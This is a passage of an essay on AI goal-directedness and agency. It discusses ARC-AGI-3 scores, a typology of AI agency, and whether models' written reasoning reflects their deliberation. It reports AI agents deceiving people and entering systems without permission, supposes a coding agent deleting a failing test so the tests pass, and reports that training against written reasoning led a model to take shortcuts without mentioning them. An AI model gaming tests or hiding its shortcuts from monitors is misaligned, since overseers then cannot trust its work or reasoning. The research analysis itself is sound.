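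This is a reasonable warning against assuming that every failure reveals a hidden aim. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from scatter, so it can rise while a system gets better. If the darts player practises until her throws land only 1 centimetre to the left on average, with a scatter of 2, her total squared error falls from 25 to 5 but her incoherence rises to 80 per cent, even though she was aiming at the bullseye the whole time. Scattered mistakes are evidence against a consistent wrong goal, but they are compatible with pursuing the right goal unreliably.

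### Games without instructions

In all these experiments, somebody told the models what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most a few keys, an undo button and a way to select a square. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that a program pressing keys at random couldn't beat any level after the first, even with a million moves.

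The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored 0.26 per cent (ARC Prize, 2026). By November, ARC Prize had recorded scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

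These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in this set-up, which The Decoder attributes to the loss of its reasoning after each action. OpenAI also ran the model with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

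The difference was still large in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives December scores in the standard set-up of 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent in the standard set-up and 97.5 per cent when it could keep its reasoning.

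ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models on equal terms. For a comparison with people, the higher scores from the system that remembered its reasoning seem fairer, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. If she forgot everything after each move except what she had written on a card, she would probably do much worse too. It can also be misleading to ask how much of an agent a *model* is, since the same network did far better as part of a system that kept its reasoning.

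GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is good evidence that it had a world model and used it to plan. But the test counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost almost \$19,000. Astra was therefore efficient in its use of moves, but the test doesn't show whether it used less time or energy than a person would.

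*ARC-AGI-3* also raises a doubt about high scores on the earlier ARC tests. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so it has less need to adapt to new ones. Such practice may also have helped models with the games. The designers tried to prevent this by making each game different and scoring models on games that weren't public, so practice alone is unlikely to explain scores close to 100 per cent.

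The foundation describes one of the abilities it tests as "goal-setting". This is accurate if it means working out what to aim for without instructions, but the designers had already decided what counted as winning. A guest who works out the rules of an unfamiliar party game by watching has discovered its goal, and she might still wonder whether the game is worth playing. The nurse who can't decide whether to become a teacher has no designer's answer to discover. The games show that AI systems can now find a goal that someone has hidden from them, but they don't test whether a system can judge which goals are worth having.

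### Whose goal it was

AI agents have sometimes carried out tasks in ways nobody intended, including by deceiving people and entering systems without permission. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) treats such incidents as possible evidence of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it do what someone asked.

If a user tells a coding agent to make a program's tests pass and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing, its behavior fits two explanations. The agent may have taken the instruction literally and pursued the user's goal as worded. Or training may have left it with a goal of its own, in the limited sense that it tries to get tests to pass whatever the user wants.

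To find out whether a coding agent works on tests because of its user's instruction or because of its training, an experimenter could make the tests worthless, much as psychologists spoil a rat's food. The user could tell the agent that she will throw the tests away tonight and only wants the program to work. An agent trying to serve her should then ignore the tests and repair the program. If it still worked on the tests, its training would explain this better than her instruction, although it might be acting out of something like habit.

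Good behaviour is a similarly ambiguous sign of a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, their success at a task becomes a weaker guide to what they are aiming at. A system may be helpful only because that serves some other objective. Researchers therefore also need evidence from inside the system, such as the evidence that a model had already selected the word "rabbit".

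Choosing a sub-goal that nobody wanted doesn't show that an agent has purposes of its own in Shea's sense. A courier who drives through a red light to deliver a parcel on time chooses to do that himself, and his employer may be horrified, but the delivery is still the employer's goal.

Fourie approaches responsibility by asking what type of agent an AI system could be, rather than how much agency it has. The typology has eight types, which combine three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. An adult human is the standard example of an individual moral agent. A corporation is a collective, legal, non-human agent, because it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name.

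Fourie classes two types of agent as controversial, and both are individual and non-human. Fourie thinks an AI system is very unlikely to qualify as a *moral* agent, but the law might treat it as a *legal* agent without settling that question. Legal status could be useful when nobody can trace an AI agent's action to a particular person. It wouldn't show whether the agent thinks, since courts deal with corporations without first asking whether they are conscious or have minds. It might also let companies avoid blame for agents they built and released, so lawmakers would have to decide who pays when an agent can't.

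### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

The nurse weighs her options in private, but many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text may not be the agent's actual deliberation, so people can't be sure of finding out what an agent is aiming at by reading it.

There are good reasons to think that the text a model writes while reasoning helps it reach its answer. Chai and Railton note that models do significantly better at many tasks when they write out intermediate steps, and several models did much worse at the ARC games when they lost their earlier reasoning. Someone multiplying large numbers on paper depends on the written figures in the same way. If a line were erased halfway through, she would have to start again or get the wrong answer.

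But models can decide things without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote anything about either. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the ARC games in OpenAI's set-up even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This suggests it needed surprisingly little written reasoning, though the set-up let it build on its earlier work, and it may have reasoned partly in its ordinary replies.

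The text a model writes can also fail to determine what it does next. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again, and then didn't. People often do this too. Someone might write "call the dentist" at the top of a list every morning for a month without calling. She has deliberated and reached a conclusion, but something else is controlling what she does.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

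Training changes whatever affects the score, and leaving a shortcut out of the text avoided the penalty just as well as not taking it. The model may therefore have stopped mentioning its shortcuts without deciding to hide them. Similarly, if a school took marks off for every mistake in pupils' rough work, they would soon hand in tidier rough work, some without any plan to deceive the teacher. Whether or not they meant to deceive, the teacher would find it harder to see how they had reached their answers.

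A model's written reasoning is best treated as evidence about its deliberation, and sometimes as part of it. Researchers can test whether a written step is part of the deliberation by changing it and seeing whether the model's action changes. For example, if an agent writes that it will avoid a file because the file is private, they could replace "private" with "public" and let it continue. If the agent then opens the file, it was probably relying on what it had written. If it still avoids the file, its reason may lie elsewhere in the network, or it may have noticed that the new sentence was wrong.
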